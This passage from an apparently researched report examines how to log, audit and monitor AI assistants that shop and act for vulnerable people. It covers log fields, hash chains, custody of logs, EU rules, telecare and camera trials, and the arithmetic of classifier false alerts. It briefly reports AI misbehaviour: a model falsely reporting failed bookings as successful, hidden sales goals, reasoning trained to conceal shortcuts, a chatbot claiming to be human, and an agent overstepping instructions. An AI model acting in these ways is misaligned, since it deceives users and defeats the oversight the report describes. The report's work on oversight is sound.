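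People who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their outlook. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, generally reassigns them within seven years. Government AI evaluators might also hope for a job at the company they evaluate, where the pay is much higher, so a ban on moving straight into such a job seems wise.

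Resident evaluators would still know little about any particular household. They could discover that a model flatters forgetful people, but not that it bought one of them the wrong tablets. They also won't be in place soon. As of 4 December 2026, the SAFE AI Act was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

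## What to log and who should hold the logs

Auditors, whether inside or outside a company, can't judge what an assistant did without a record of it. Most assistants keep a chat history, which holds what the user said and what the assistant replied. Julie Wongbandue was able to work out from a chat history that Billie was a chatbot. But a chat history isn't enough to audit an assistant that shops, because it may not show what the assistant looked up, what it sent to the shop, or whether anything arrived.

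### One entry, field by field

Suppose a woman with dementia lives alone, and her son finds a second kettle in her kitchen. She tells him she never asked for it. A usable log entry for the purchase would need at least the eight fields below, which are filled in for this example.

| Field | What it holds | The kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When each step happened | 10 November 2026: request at 10:02, order at 10:04 |
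| Model version | The exact model, the vendor's hidden instructions and the household's settings at that moment | Model of 28 October; instructions, version 41; purchases under £50 need only the user's approval |
| Request | The user's own words | "The kettle's gone funny, can you sort it out?" |
| Information consulted | Every page, file and stored memory the assistant opened, and what it found there | Order history (kettle, £25, bought 20 October, one-year guarantee); three kettles at one shop, the first with a "sponsored" label |
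| Reply | What the assistant told the user | "I've found a nice one for £25. Shall I order it?" |
| Action taken | What the assistant sent to anyone else | Order for the sponsored kettle, with the shop's order number |
| Approval | The question, the answer and who gave it | User, by voice, 10:03: "Oh, yes please" |
| Outcome | What happened next, preferably from someone other than the assistant | Shop: delivered 12 November. Bank: £25 paid. User, 12 November: "What's this? I've got one" |

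The son can tell from this that his mother did ask for help with a kettle and say yes, so nobody has stolen her card. He can also tell, as he could not from the chat history alone, that the assistant had opened the record of the October order. It mentioned neither the order nor the guarantee, so she approved the purchase without the fact most likely to change her mind. The assistant was at fault whatever she now remembers, and he has good grounds for sending the new kettle back.

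The entry does not show whether she understood when she said "yes please", or whether the old kettle was only switched off at the wall. The son also cannot tell whether the assistant chose the new kettle because somebody had paid to promote it. An auditor with access to the same model version could test this by repeating the request 20 times, then moving the "sponsored" label to another kettle and repeating it 20 more times. Jiang and colleagues exposed hidden sales goals in much the same way. But vendors retire old models, so they would have to keep each version working for as long as anyone might dispute what it did.

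The log needs separate fields for the assistant's reply and its action because the two can differ. A model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, and a log based on its replies would record those bookings as successful. For the same reason, the information in the outcome field should come from the shop, the bank or the user. This field can also preserve a complaint that the user forgets by evening.

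Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an auditor would want to see it, but it is weak evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The run was small and produced no model that went on sale, according to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. An auditor should therefore treat the reasoning as a source of leads. If it mentions a commission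 on the sponsored kettle, the auditor should follow that up, but innocent-sounding reasoning does not clear the assistant.

### Detecting changes to a log

A vendor that faces a complaint has a motive to tidy up the entry. A hash chain can expose this. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, which is always the same for the same text and, for practical purposes, different for any other. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters. In a chain, each fingerprint depends on the new entry and on the fingerprint before it:

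*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the *n*th entry, *h*ₙ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function.

In a toy version that uses ordinary arithmetic, the entries are purchases of £12, £25 and £9. Each fingerprint is the last two digits of the sum of the new amount and seven times the previous fingerprint, starting from zero. The fingerprints are 12, 09 (from 7 × 12 + 25 = 109) and 72 (from 7 × 9 + 9). If somebody later changes the £25 to £15, the second fingerprint becomes 99 and the third becomes 02, so anyone who wrote down 72 will know that something has changed. A forger could get back to 72 by also changing the last purchase to £79, but nobody knows a practical way to do the equivalent with SHA-256.

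Someone other than the vendor has to keep a copy of the log's latest fingerprint, because a vendor with the only copy could change an entry and recompute every later fingerprint, leaving no visible break in the chain. The vendor should therefore send out the latest fingerprint every day, perhaps to the phone of the niece the user chose as auditor. In 1995 Surety, an American company that certifies documents, began printing a weekly fingerprint of its customers' records among the notices in *The New York Times*, where nobody could quietly replace it.

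Even with daily deposits, the chain can only reveal changes to entries logged before the latest deposit, and it cannot show that those entries were true. If the assistant records a "yes" that the user never gave, the chain preserves the false entry. If the assistant never records an order, the chain shows no gap, because the next recorded event takes the next place. A vendor could also keep two chains and show one to the niece and the other to a regulator, and neither would notice unless they compared fingerprints.

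Browser makers have partly solved the problem of missing log entries. Since 2018, Google's Chrome has rejected new website security certificates unless they carry proof that public logs have received them, which makes an unlogged certificate nearly useless. A bank could likewise refuse any payment an assistant sends without a receipt from whoever keeps the log. This would not work for conversation, because no third party has to accept an assistant's advice before it reaches the user.

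### What care providers leave out

Missing entries are a serious problem in care records. American nursing homes must record residents' falls in regular assessments, which Medicare uses to publish each home's fall rate on its Care Compare website. In *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) compared a year of assessments with hospital bills. The bills showed 42,236 falls in which a resident with Medicare cover suffered a major injury, such as a broken bone, and went into hospital. The homes did not report 18,369 of these falls, or 43 per cent.

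Homes with the lowest published fall rates (0 to 2 per cent) left out almost two-thirds of these falls, while homes with the highest (5 per cent or more) left out about a third. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because leaving out falls lowers the published rate. If two similar homes have ten falls each, and one reports three while the other reports seven, the first home's published rate will be less than half the second's. The share left out hardly varied with the overall star rating, which also reflects staffing and inspections. It was 45 per cent at five-star homes and 43 per cent at one-star homes. One five-star home in New York reported only 3 of its 13 falls, and its published rate was 1.3 per cent, against a national average of 3.4 per cent.

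HHS OIG did not determine why the homes left out falls. The homes have a motive to look safe, and for-profit homes left out a larger share of falls (45 per cent) than non-profit (39 per cent) or government-owned ones (33 per cent). But homes left out 54 per cent of falls among short-stay residents and only 27 per cent among long-stay residents, which may mean that staff take less care with the paperwork of people they hardly know.

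Reporting was worse in home care. HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls*, published in 2023, found that agencies' assessments omitted 55 per cent of such falls. Many patients who fell and went into hospital had no assessment for that stay. Agencies with low published fall rates left out 78 per cent, according to AAPC, a trade body for medical coders.

A vendor that calculates its error rate from its own logs could look good because it failed to record errors, just as a nursing home could by not reporting falls. HHS OIG could check the homes' reports only because hospitals keep separate bills in order to get paid, and it did not assess falls that never led to a hospital stay. When an assistant buys something, bank statements and shop receipts can provide a similar check, but if it gives bad advice about medication, the only record may be the vendor's own.

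Medicare's managers agreed with the inspector general. In November 2025 they published specifications for a new falls measure that uses bills as well as assessments, according to HHS OIG's *Serious Falls in Nursing Homes* (2026).

### Records kept by shops and banks

Current proposals for logging AI agents owe much to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which suggested that an agent's operator should log its inputs and outputs, and that the businesses it deals with, such as a flight-booking site, should keep logs too. The operator's log would be more useful for working out how the agent came to act, and a business's log would be more useful for understanding the effects of its own service.

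Chan and colleagues also proposed agent identifiers, which are marks on an agent's messages that show the recipient that they came from an AI agent, and perhaps which one. An identifier could link to an "agent card" with details such as the underlying model, the tools the agent can use, and the people and companies responsible for it. If several shops complained about one agent, a regulator could use the identifier to find the company that runs it and ask for an investigation. In the kettle case, an identifier would help to show whether the order came from the assistant or from someone at the mother's computer, but not whether she needed a kettle. Chan and colleagues presented these measures as options that need more research, partly because of privacy risks.

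Identifiers have since made some progress, probably because shops and banks want them too. In July 2025 OpenAI launched an agent in ChatGPT that cryptographically signs its requests to websites, so a site can check where they came from. Visa's protocol for shopping agents, published in October 2025, uses a similar technique. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed "mandates" that record what the user authorised and what was in the basket.

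A mandate could be very useful to the son, but the shop may cite it as proof of his mother's consent when he asks for a refund.

Not all AI agents identify themselves to the websites they use. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that it had disguised its shopping agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user should have the same access as the user. Even if that argument is right, a household that wants an independent record of its agent's actions is better off with an agent that identifies itself.

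Activity logs have developed mainly in workplaces. OpenAI and Anthropic offer business plans that let an administrator export records of employees' use, while ordinary customers can usually download their own chat history. An employer can therefore get a better record of what an employee's assistant did than a daughter can get of what her mother's assistant did.

### Electronic Visit Verification

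Home care is a cautionary example of compulsory logging. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires American states to use Electronic Visit Verification for personal care and home health visits paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. States that don't comply lose some federal money. The system must record the type of service, who received it, who provided it, the date, the location, and the start and end times. Many workers use a phone app that reports their position by GPS, although some states accept a call from the client's landline or a code from a device fixed in the home. The rule took effect for personal care in 2020 and for home health care in 2023, with extensions for many states.

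Supporters expected it to reduce fraud and missed visits, but there are few good measurements of its effects. Even measured savings would be hard to interpret. If an agency's claims fell by 5 per cent after it introduced the app, some of the missing claims might be for visits that never happened, and others for real visits that the app failed to register. The record also doesn't cover the care itself, so a worker who washed and fed a man would produce the same entries as one who spent the hour on her phone in his kitchen.

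Disabled people have objected to the system since its early days. The National Council on Independent Living, an American disability organisation, and other campaigners argued that tracking a care worker also tracks the person who receives the care. Many disabled people take a worker with them to a job, a shop or a friend's house, and some systems flag a visit that starts or ends away from home. In a 2021 report on the system, Alexandra Mateescu of Data & Society described workers who lost time and pay to faulty apps and had to correct records by hand. The people they cared for could suffer too, since a worker who isn't paid may leave.

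California's largest home care programme at first used a less intrusive design, which let workers record their location as "home" or "community". Federal officials did not accept this, so since July 2023 the state has recorded the electronic location of workers who do not live with the person they care for when they check in or out at that person's home.

Most of these objections are about who chose what the log records. The payer wanted to know whether a worker had turned up, so the log records that, but it is little help to a disabled man who wants to complain about rough handling. The designers of an assistant's log should start with the disputes that users and their families are likely to have. For example, settling a dispute about the kettle does not require a record of the mother's location.

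### Logging duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act also requires logging, but only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor it in use. These rules would allow nearly all the fields in the kettle entry but don't require any particular one. The Act does not give specific guidance on what data to record, as appliedAI Institute points out, and it lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

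Article 19, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the system's provider (usually the vendor) to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the people or organisations that use the system under their own authority.

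None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The amendments came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, for which the law firm Cobalt gives the examples of recruitment, creditworthiness and border control. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, machinery and lifts.

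Most personal assistants will fall outside the EU AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems even once those rules apply. Chatting, shopping and setting reminders are not on the list in Annex III. AI can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, so the AI that controls a lift may have to keep logs from August 2028. But under the amending regulation, systems meant solely for user assistance or convenience do not have a safety function. An assistant could still qualify as high-risk if it is sold as a medical device that needs outside certification, or if it is designed to infer its user's emotions from her voice, because Annex III includes emotion recognition.

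Families would have no logging duties, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. A home care agency that gave its clients a high-risk assistant would probably count as a deployer and have to keep the logs it controls.

Data protection law is more useful for now. People in the EU and the UK can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and the company normally has a month to reply. The UK's data protection regulator considers it reasonable to assume that someone with power of attorney over a person's property and affairs can make this request for them. The son could ask for his mother's records if she had granted him that power, but the vendor does not have to create the fields he needs.

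### Who should keep the log

The vendor can keep the log most easily because it already has the data. Even a user who exchanges 60,000 words a week with an assistant would produce less than 20 megabytes of text a year. But the vendor is also the party under audit, and it may delete the log, use it for training or lose interest in it when the product closes. A hash chain, with hashes deposited with an outside party, would expose alterations and deletions but could not restore deleted text.

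A copy of the logs kept by the family, on a small computer at home or in a relative's online storage, would survive if the vendor closed. The son could also show it to his bank the same afternoon. But families lose passwords and replace laptops. A relative who is stealing from the user could destroy the evidence of payments he approved himself, and a nosy one could read every conversation.

An independent custodian, such as a charity, a solicitor or a specialist company, would have less reason to tamper with the log or to pry. Chan and colleagues mention data trusts as one way to limit abuse. In a data trust, accountable representatives decide how to use people's data. But somebody would have to pay the custodian and check its security, and a store of thousands of vulnerable people's conversations would be an obvious target for thieves. The custodian would also receive only what the vendor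 sent.

It seems best to divide the log. The vendor could keep the full text in encrypted form and send the daily fingerprint to the custodian. The niece could receive the list of actions, without the conversations, and compare it with the bank's records. Two of the three parties would have to agree before anyone could read a conversation. In 1979, Adi Shamir worked out a way to enforce such a rule. For example, the key to the log might be the number 7. The line *y* = 7 + 3*x* crosses the vertical axis at 7, and each party receives one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16) on it. Any two parties can combine their points to find the line and therefore the 7, but one party can't, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock.

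With this arrangement the niece could open the log with the custodian if the vendor refused to cooperate, or with the vendor if the custodian went bankrupt. The vendor could still see the conversation as it happens, since most assistants run on the vendor's computers. The vendor would also have to destroy its own copy of the key, and the family would have to trust that it had unless an outside auditor checked.

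Logs can also reach people the user never had in mind. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld an order that OpenAI hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it for copyright infringement. The users were not parties to the case. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over much of what people do, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. They recommend giving each reader only the detail and records needed for a legitimate purpose. For example, a regulator may need only totals or a small sample, while an investigator who wants an identifiable person's records should have to show a compelling need.

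Records of actions should also be kept longer than conversations. The EU's six-month minimum would be too short for a son who notices after two years that his mother has been paying for five subscriptions. Records of payments, messages to other people and changes to settings could last six years, the usual time limit for contract claims in England. Conversations are more intimate and could be deleted after a few months unless someone has raised a concern. Deleting them need not break the hash chain if the chain holds only a fingerprint of each conversation, computed from the text and a random number. The random number prevents anyone from working out a short message by trying likely ones. When the vendor deletes the text and the random number, the fingerprint stays and the chain can still be verified.

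Some users will want to talk without a record, like the man who told Meng and colleagues that he did not dare to say everything. An "off the record" button would allow this, but a fraudster on the phone could tell a confused user to press it. The log should therefore still show when the unrecorded conversation started and ended, and the assistant should not be able to spend money or contact anyone during it.

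## Remote monitoring and alerts

A log protects the user only if somebody reads it, and a carer who already provides 30 hours of care a week may never find the time. Remote monitoring can spare carers the reading by alerting them only when something looks wrong. Most monitoring products available to families track the user, through door sensors, fall detectors, cameras or location tags. Monitoring the assistant instead means scanning its conversations and checking what it sends, books and buys.

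### Watching the user and watching the assistant

The tracking tag in Thongbue Wongbandue's jacket worked, but his family learned nothing from it about Billie. Even with a motion sensor in every room and a camera in the kitchen, they would have seen only a man sitting with his phone. Sensors detect physical events, such as a fall, a missed meal or a door opening at night. An assistant that steers its user to an expensive pharmacy, or encourages him to distrust his daughter, may cause no such event for months.

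Sensors are more useful as an independent record that the assistant did not create and cannot alter. Suppose the assistant logs that it reminded a woman at eight to take her tablets and that she said she had taken them. A dispenser that records each opening could show that the compartment stayed shut, although an opening would not prove that she swallowed the tablets. A front-door sensor could show that nobody came in on the afternoon when the assistant reported a nurse's visit. But the sensor data must reach the auditor without passing through the assistant, and in many homes one company supplies the smart speaker, the doorbell and the app that controls them both.

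Listening devices do some of both jobs. Rowlands (2026), in *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching*, summarises an article by Steven Blum, who monitors his 86-year-old father from 5,000 miles away with an AI device called Sensi. It records coughs, toilet flushes and snippets of private conversation. A device like this might catch a voice assistant lying aloud, though it would miss anything on a screen or in an order placed with a shop. It also records much of the rest of the father's life. Blum asks for his father's consent, but Rowlands notes the doubt raised in the article about whether a man of 86 can truly grasp what he is agreeing to. His age alone is no reason to think he can't, since many younger people would struggle to picture what a microphone picks up in a year.

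### Trials of telecare

British councils have for many years supplied telecare, which links alarms and sensors in the home to a monitoring centre. Its supporters hoped it would keep people out of hospital and care homes. *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 2013) reports results from the largest trial, the Whole Systems Demonstrator. Researchers recruited 2,600 people with social care needs from 217 general practices in Cornwall, Kent and Newham. They randomised whole practices, so all participants at a practice got the same treatment. The telecare group received a base unit, a pendant alarm and, on average, about four other devices from a list of 27, which included bed sensors, fall detectors and flood detectors. The comparison group received usual care, which sometimes included a pendant alarm.

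Over 12 months, 46.8 per cent of the telecare group went into hospital, compared with 49.2 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Deaths and care-home admissions hardly differed. The researchers designed the trial to detect a relative fall of 17.5 per cent in the share of people going into hospital. The results make a fall that large unlikely, but are compatible with a fall of up to 12.9 per cent. The trial is weaker evidence about care homes, because only about 3 per cent of each group moved into one permanently.

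ATTILA, a later trial, focused on people with dementia. *Assistive technology and telecare to maintain independent living at home* (Gathercole, Bradley and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers recruited 495 people in 12 English council areas and randomly assigned 248 to a full package of technology, which a health or social care professional chose to suit each person's needs. The other 247 got a basic package with a pendant alarm, unmonitored smoke and carbon monoxide detectors, and a key safe, so the trial measured the effect of the additional technology.

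People with the full package moved into care at 0.76 times the rate of the others (95 per cent confidence interval 0.58 to 1.01). The two groups had differed at the start in how well they managed everyday activities, and adjusting for this changed the ratio to 0.84 (0.63 to 1.12), which is consistent with a useful benefit or a small harm. Carers were no less burdened, depressed or anxious, and costs did not differ significantly.

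Relatives may not notice if monitoring makes the user's life slightly worse. After 104 weeks, the full-package group had 0.105 fewer quality-adjusted life years than the comparison group, based on participants' own ratings of their health. That is equivalent to losing about 38 days of perfect health. The groups did not differ when other people rated the participants' health for them. The difference in self-ratings may well be a fluke, since its confidence interval nearly reaches zero and many assessments were missing.

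Other research has not been much more encouraging. In an American trial published in 2019, Joseph Gaugler and colleagues randomly assigned 132 people with dementia and their family carers to have activity sensors in the home or not. They found no significant overall benefit for carers after six months. *Digital interventions for people with dementia and carers*, which draws on a rapid review for England's health department, found little evidence that digital technology improves health, independence or quality of life, and almost none that it is worth the money.

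These trials measured what happened to people, but an auditor is first concerned with detection. A fall detector can work perfectly and still not prevent a hospital admission, because it sends an alert only after the person has fallen. An assistant's mistakes are often easier to undo. For example, a son who hears about a kettle on the day his mother orders it can cancel the order. Monitoring may therefore be more useful for assistants than it was for falls, but nobody appears to have tested this in a trial.

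### What Medicare gets for its money

In the United States, Medicare pays clinics for remote patient monitoring, in which a device at home sends readings such as blood pressure or weight to the clinic. Nearly a million people received the service in 2024, according to *Billing for Remote Patient Monitoring in Medicare* (2025) by HHS OIG, the inspector general's office that uncovered the missing falls in nursing homes. TechTarget's *Medicare RPM payments spike spurs HHS-OIG oversight* puts that year's payments at $536 million, 31 per cent more than in 2023.

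Remote patient monitoring has three components: setting up the device and explaining it, supplying it, and using the readings to manage treatment. An earlier report, HHS OIG's *Additional Oversight of Remote Patient Monitoring in Medicare Is Needed*, found that about 43 per cent of monitored patients did not receive all three. Medicare also lacked basic information, including who had ordered the monitoring. By 2025 the inspector general was looking for practices that billed for many patients they had never treated before, or for several devices for one patient in the same month. These patterns are only warning signs, because the inspector general did not review medical records or confirm that any particular practice had committed fraud, according to the law firm McDonald Hopkins' *OIG report identifies remote patient monitoring billing compliance concerns*.

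Medicare had planned to stop paying in January 2027 for monitoring by outside companies that contract with clinics. It postponed the change until January 2029 after an outcry from the virtual care industry (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years*). Four of the five recommendations in the inspector general's earlier report remain open, including one to identify and monitor the companies that bill.

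Anyone who pays a company to monitor AI assistants could make the same mistake. A company that charges a monthly fee per user gets paid whether or not anybody acts on its alerts. Paying per alert would be worse, because it would reward false alerts. The buyer should at least demand a record of what somebody did about each alert.

### Cameras in care-home rooms

Some families have set up monitoring themselves because they distrusted the people providing care. In 2011 Jean Peters and her siblings moved their mother, Jackie Hourigan, into an assisted living facility in Minnesota. KFF Health News' *Why Cameras Are Popping Up in Eldercare Facilities* reports that Hourigan, who was developing memory problems, lost weight and had unexplained bruises, and that administrators offered excuses. The family put a cheap camera on top of her refrigerator and watched on their phones. They saw her go for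 hours in soiled clothes and saw an aide berate her and handle her roughly. Peters later helped found a group that lobbied for a state law on cameras, which Minnesota passed in 2019. By KFF Health News' count, 18 states now have such a law.

Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Electronic Monitoring in Certain Facilities*, a resident who cannot give valid consent to monitoring can still refuse it. A representative can consent for her only if a medical professional has found that she cannot understand the monitoring and its possible consequences. The representative must still explain to her what the device is, who may see the recordings and that she can refuse. If she declines, in words or by a gesture, the representative cannot overrule her.

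The same rule would suit an assistant's monitor, except for large payments. A fraudster, or the assistant itself, could talk a confused user into refusing monitoring, so it would be prudent to keep watching these payments even after the user objects.

In Minnesota, a roommate must consent to the camera in writing and can withdraw consent at any time. If the roommate refuses, the facility must offer the resident who wants the camera another shared room if one is available. A resident who prefers a private room has to pay for it. The Code of Virginia allows video but not sound when there is a roommate.

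Monitoring an assistant can affect other people's privacy, much as monitoring a shared room affects a roommate's. A granddaughter who sends messages through the assistant, or a care worker who chats in front of the speaker, has not agreed to let the niece read what they say. Giving the niece a list of the assistant's actions without the conversations would resemble Virginia's compromise.

Minnesota residents can also have the camera switched off while they dress, or during a visit from a lawyer, financial planner or intimate partner. Critics of cameras doubt that residents or overstretched staff will remember to switch them off. Monitoring software could apply such exceptions more reliably, for example by never scanning messages to the user's solicitor. This matters most when the user needs to tell the solicitor about the relative who receives the alerts.

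Families sometimes have good reason not to announce a camera. In *Regulating Privacy in Public/Private Space*, Levy, Kilgour and Berridge (2019) recount that another Minnesota family, the Papps, complained that nursing home staff unplugged their camera and turned it away from the bed. A son-in-law bolted it to the furniture. Minnesota law now forbids tampering and lets a family that reasonably fears retaliation record for up to 14 days without telling the facility, provided an independent ombudsman receives the consent form. An assistant's vendor could block an outside monitor less noticeably than the staff did, with an update that stops the monitor from connecting.

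Nobody knows how much abuse these cameras detect. Levy and colleagues found virtually no research on whether they detect or deter it, and Clara Berridge, a coauthor, later told KFF Health News that the bills cited none. The Hourigan case proves that a camera can reveal neglect. But families who watch for a year and see nothing wrong don't usually make the news, and without a count of them nobody can calculate a detection rate. When Berridge surveyed 273 employees of care facilities in 2016, their most common concern was privacy, and some feared that cameras would damage relationships between residents and staff. Their answers may reflect self-interest as well as knowledge of the work.

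Cameras protect only residents who have somebody to buy one, install it and watch. Monitoring of AI assistants would have the same limit if families had to arrange it themselves.

### How vendors scan conversations

Vendors already hold the conversations, so they need only software to scan them. The basic tool is a classifier, a model that reads a message or an exchange and scores how likely it is to belong to some category, such as self-harm. If the score exceeds a threshold set by the vendor, the system might block the reply, show a helpline number or queue the conversation for a person to read. A lower threshold catches more harm but also raises more false alerts.

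OpenAI said in August 2025 that when it detected users planning to harm other people, it sent their conversations to a small team of trained reviewers, who could ban accounts and alert the police to imminent threats. It said it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, to protect users' privacy. It also admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which lonely users are likely to have.

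That October OpenAI published estimates of how often such conversations occur. In a given week, about 0.15 per cent of users sent messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, the first group would number about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change estimates of such rare events considerably. Human judgment is uncertain too, since the clinicians OpenAI asked to rate the model's replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

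Vendors can also look for patterns without reading individual conversations. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, was an early example. One model records the topic and other features of each conversation, and software groups similar conversations. A model instructed to leave out private details then writes a title and summary for each group. The system discards groups that are too small, and analysts see only what remains. In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy.

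Clio could reveal a widespread fault, but it is nearly useless for discovering that a model misled one user, because it protects privacy by discarding small groups of conversations. Anthropic lets a few authorised staff trace suspicious patterns back to accounts, but they can do this only after a pattern has appeared.

Classifiers have become very precise on some narrow subjects. In January 2026 Anthropic described a system that guards against requests for help with dangerous weapons. A check that needs little computing power reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a check that needs more. In a test on real traffic, the system refused only 0.05 per cent of requests. But a request for a nerve agent looks much the same whoever sends it, while a classifier could recognise a mistaken order for a kettle only if it knew that the user already had a good one.

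Nearly all this scanning covers what users might do or feel, or a few catastrophic subjects. A household needs a monitor that focuses on the assistant. It might look for claims to be human, proposals to meet, pressure to keep secrets, and reports of success that don't match the shop's records. Some checks don't need a classifier; a simple program could flag an order for a product the user bought three weeks ago. Billie's claim to be real would also have been easy to detect, if Meta's standards had forbidden it.

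### The arithmetic of false alerts

A trial by South Australia's health department showed that too many alerts can cause problems. The department tested AI cameras at two of its residential care sites from March 2021 to March 2022, according to its *Evaluation of the CCTV Pilot Project*. The system was meant to detect falls, screams and calls for help. An off-site monitoring centre telephoned staff about each detection, Crikey (2022) reported.

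Parliament of South Australia's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial* (2022), a government answer to a parliamentary question, reports about 12,000 false alerts, which occurred because the system could not distinguish true events from ordinary movements and sounds. That is about 16 a day at each site if spread evenly over the full year. By the final months staff could no longer respond to every alert, and at least once they ignored one about a resident who had fallen. The project cost A$839,564. Its evaluators found no evidence that the cameras had made care better or worse, according to InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts*.

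A much more accurate system can have the same problem if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose an assistant does something harmful in 1 exchange in 1,000. A classifier catches 90 per cent of the harmful exchanges (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones (its false-alert rate). Out of 100,000 exchanges, 100 are harmful and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts, or about 8 per cent, are real. In general, if *p* is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alert rate, then

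share of alerts that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A user who has 30 exchanges a day has 10,950 a year. The family would get about 10 real alerts and 110 false ones in that year, roughly one every three days. They would probably read only the first few carefully.

If the classifier caught every harmful exchange, the share of alerts that are real would rise only from 8 to 9 per cent. Reducing the false-alert rate to 0.05 per cent, the rate Anthropic achieved for weapons, would raise that share to 64 per cent and leave the family with five or six false alerts a year. The alerts become less informative as the assistant improves. If it did harm in only 1 exchange in 10,000, the family would still get about 110 alerts a year, only one of them real.

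The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption. Sharma and colleagues found lower rates of severe distortion in Claude's conversations, but they did not count unwanted purchases. Some users would also trigger more false alerts than others. A woman who asks every morning whether her late husband has phoned could trigger the same alert each time, though grouping repeated alerts would help. A classifier that reads one exchange at a time can also miss harm that builds up slowly, such as a new subscription every month.

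For subtler harms, 1 per cent is optimistic. Jiang and colleagues' best detectors of exploitative sales talk were wrong about 17 per cent of the time. If they flagged harmless talk at the same rate as they missed exploitative talk, an assistant that recommended five products a day would trigger nearly one false alert a day.

The usual remedy is a second stage of review, in which a person or a more capable model reads each flagged exchange with more context and decides whether to tell the family. Suppose this reviewer passes on 90 per cent of the real alerts and 5 per cent of the false ones. For one household over a year, the results would be:

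| | Real alerts | False alerts | Harmful exchanges missed | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 9.9 | 109 | 1.1 | 8% |
| Classifier, then reviewer | 8.9 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 62% |

The family now gets an alert about once every three and a half weeks, and most are real. But the number of missed cases has nearly doubled, because the reviewer dismisses some real alerts.

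Published results show the same trade-off. In March 2026 Anthropic reported on a two-stage check of the actions its coding agent takes without asking permission. The quick first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions, and adding a second stage that reasons about the flagged actions cut this to 0.4 per cent. But the full system missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions, more than the first stage alone missed.

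At three minutes an alert, a human reviewer would spend about six hours a year on one household, which would cost £90 at £15 an hour. Much of that time would go on reading about 110 harmless but possibly intimate passages. A queue of alerts would also delay review. Linda Wongbandue had less than a day to stop her husband, so a reviewer who got to the alert the next morning would have been too late.

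A second model would be a quicker and cheaper reviewer, but the figures in the table depend on it making different mistakes from the classifier. If both models read a chatbot's invitation to New York as friendly, the second review adds nothing. The reviewer also needs information that the classifier lacked. In South Australia, false alerts from the cameras reached staff even though they went through other people first. With the order history, a reviewer can dismiss a false alert about a kettle in seconds instead of guessing from the sentence the classifier already read.

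### What the user dares to say

The main objection to monitoring conversations is that people who know about it may stop confiding, as one of the men Meng and colleagues interviewed had done. This would be a loss for somebody with few other people to talk to, and it could also make the user less safe. If a woman hides from her assistant that a new friend has asked her for money, the assistant cannot warn her and the monitor has nothing to flag. Healthy adults react to surveillance too. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the June 2013 news of mass surveillance by the US government.

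People may mind software reading their conversations less than they mind a person doing so. In an experiment that Gale Lucas and colleagues published in 2014, 239 people talked to a computer-generated interviewer on a screen. Some were told that software controlled it, and others that a person did. Those who believed it was software were less afraid to disclose personal information and showed sadness more openly. This suggests that automatic scanning would inhibit users less than a daughter reading transcripts. But each false alert may lead a person to read a passage, so users could not rely on a promise that "only software reads this" if there were 110 false alerts a year. Reducing false alerts therefore protects users' privacy as well as making the alerts less annoying for the family.

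A monitor could also scan only the assistant's side of the conversation. This may reduce accuracy only slightly, since Jiang and colleagues' detectors did nearly as well without the customer's message. The monitor would still see some of the user's secrets, because assistants often repeat what people tell them, but it would at least be checking for the assistant's faults rather than the user's.

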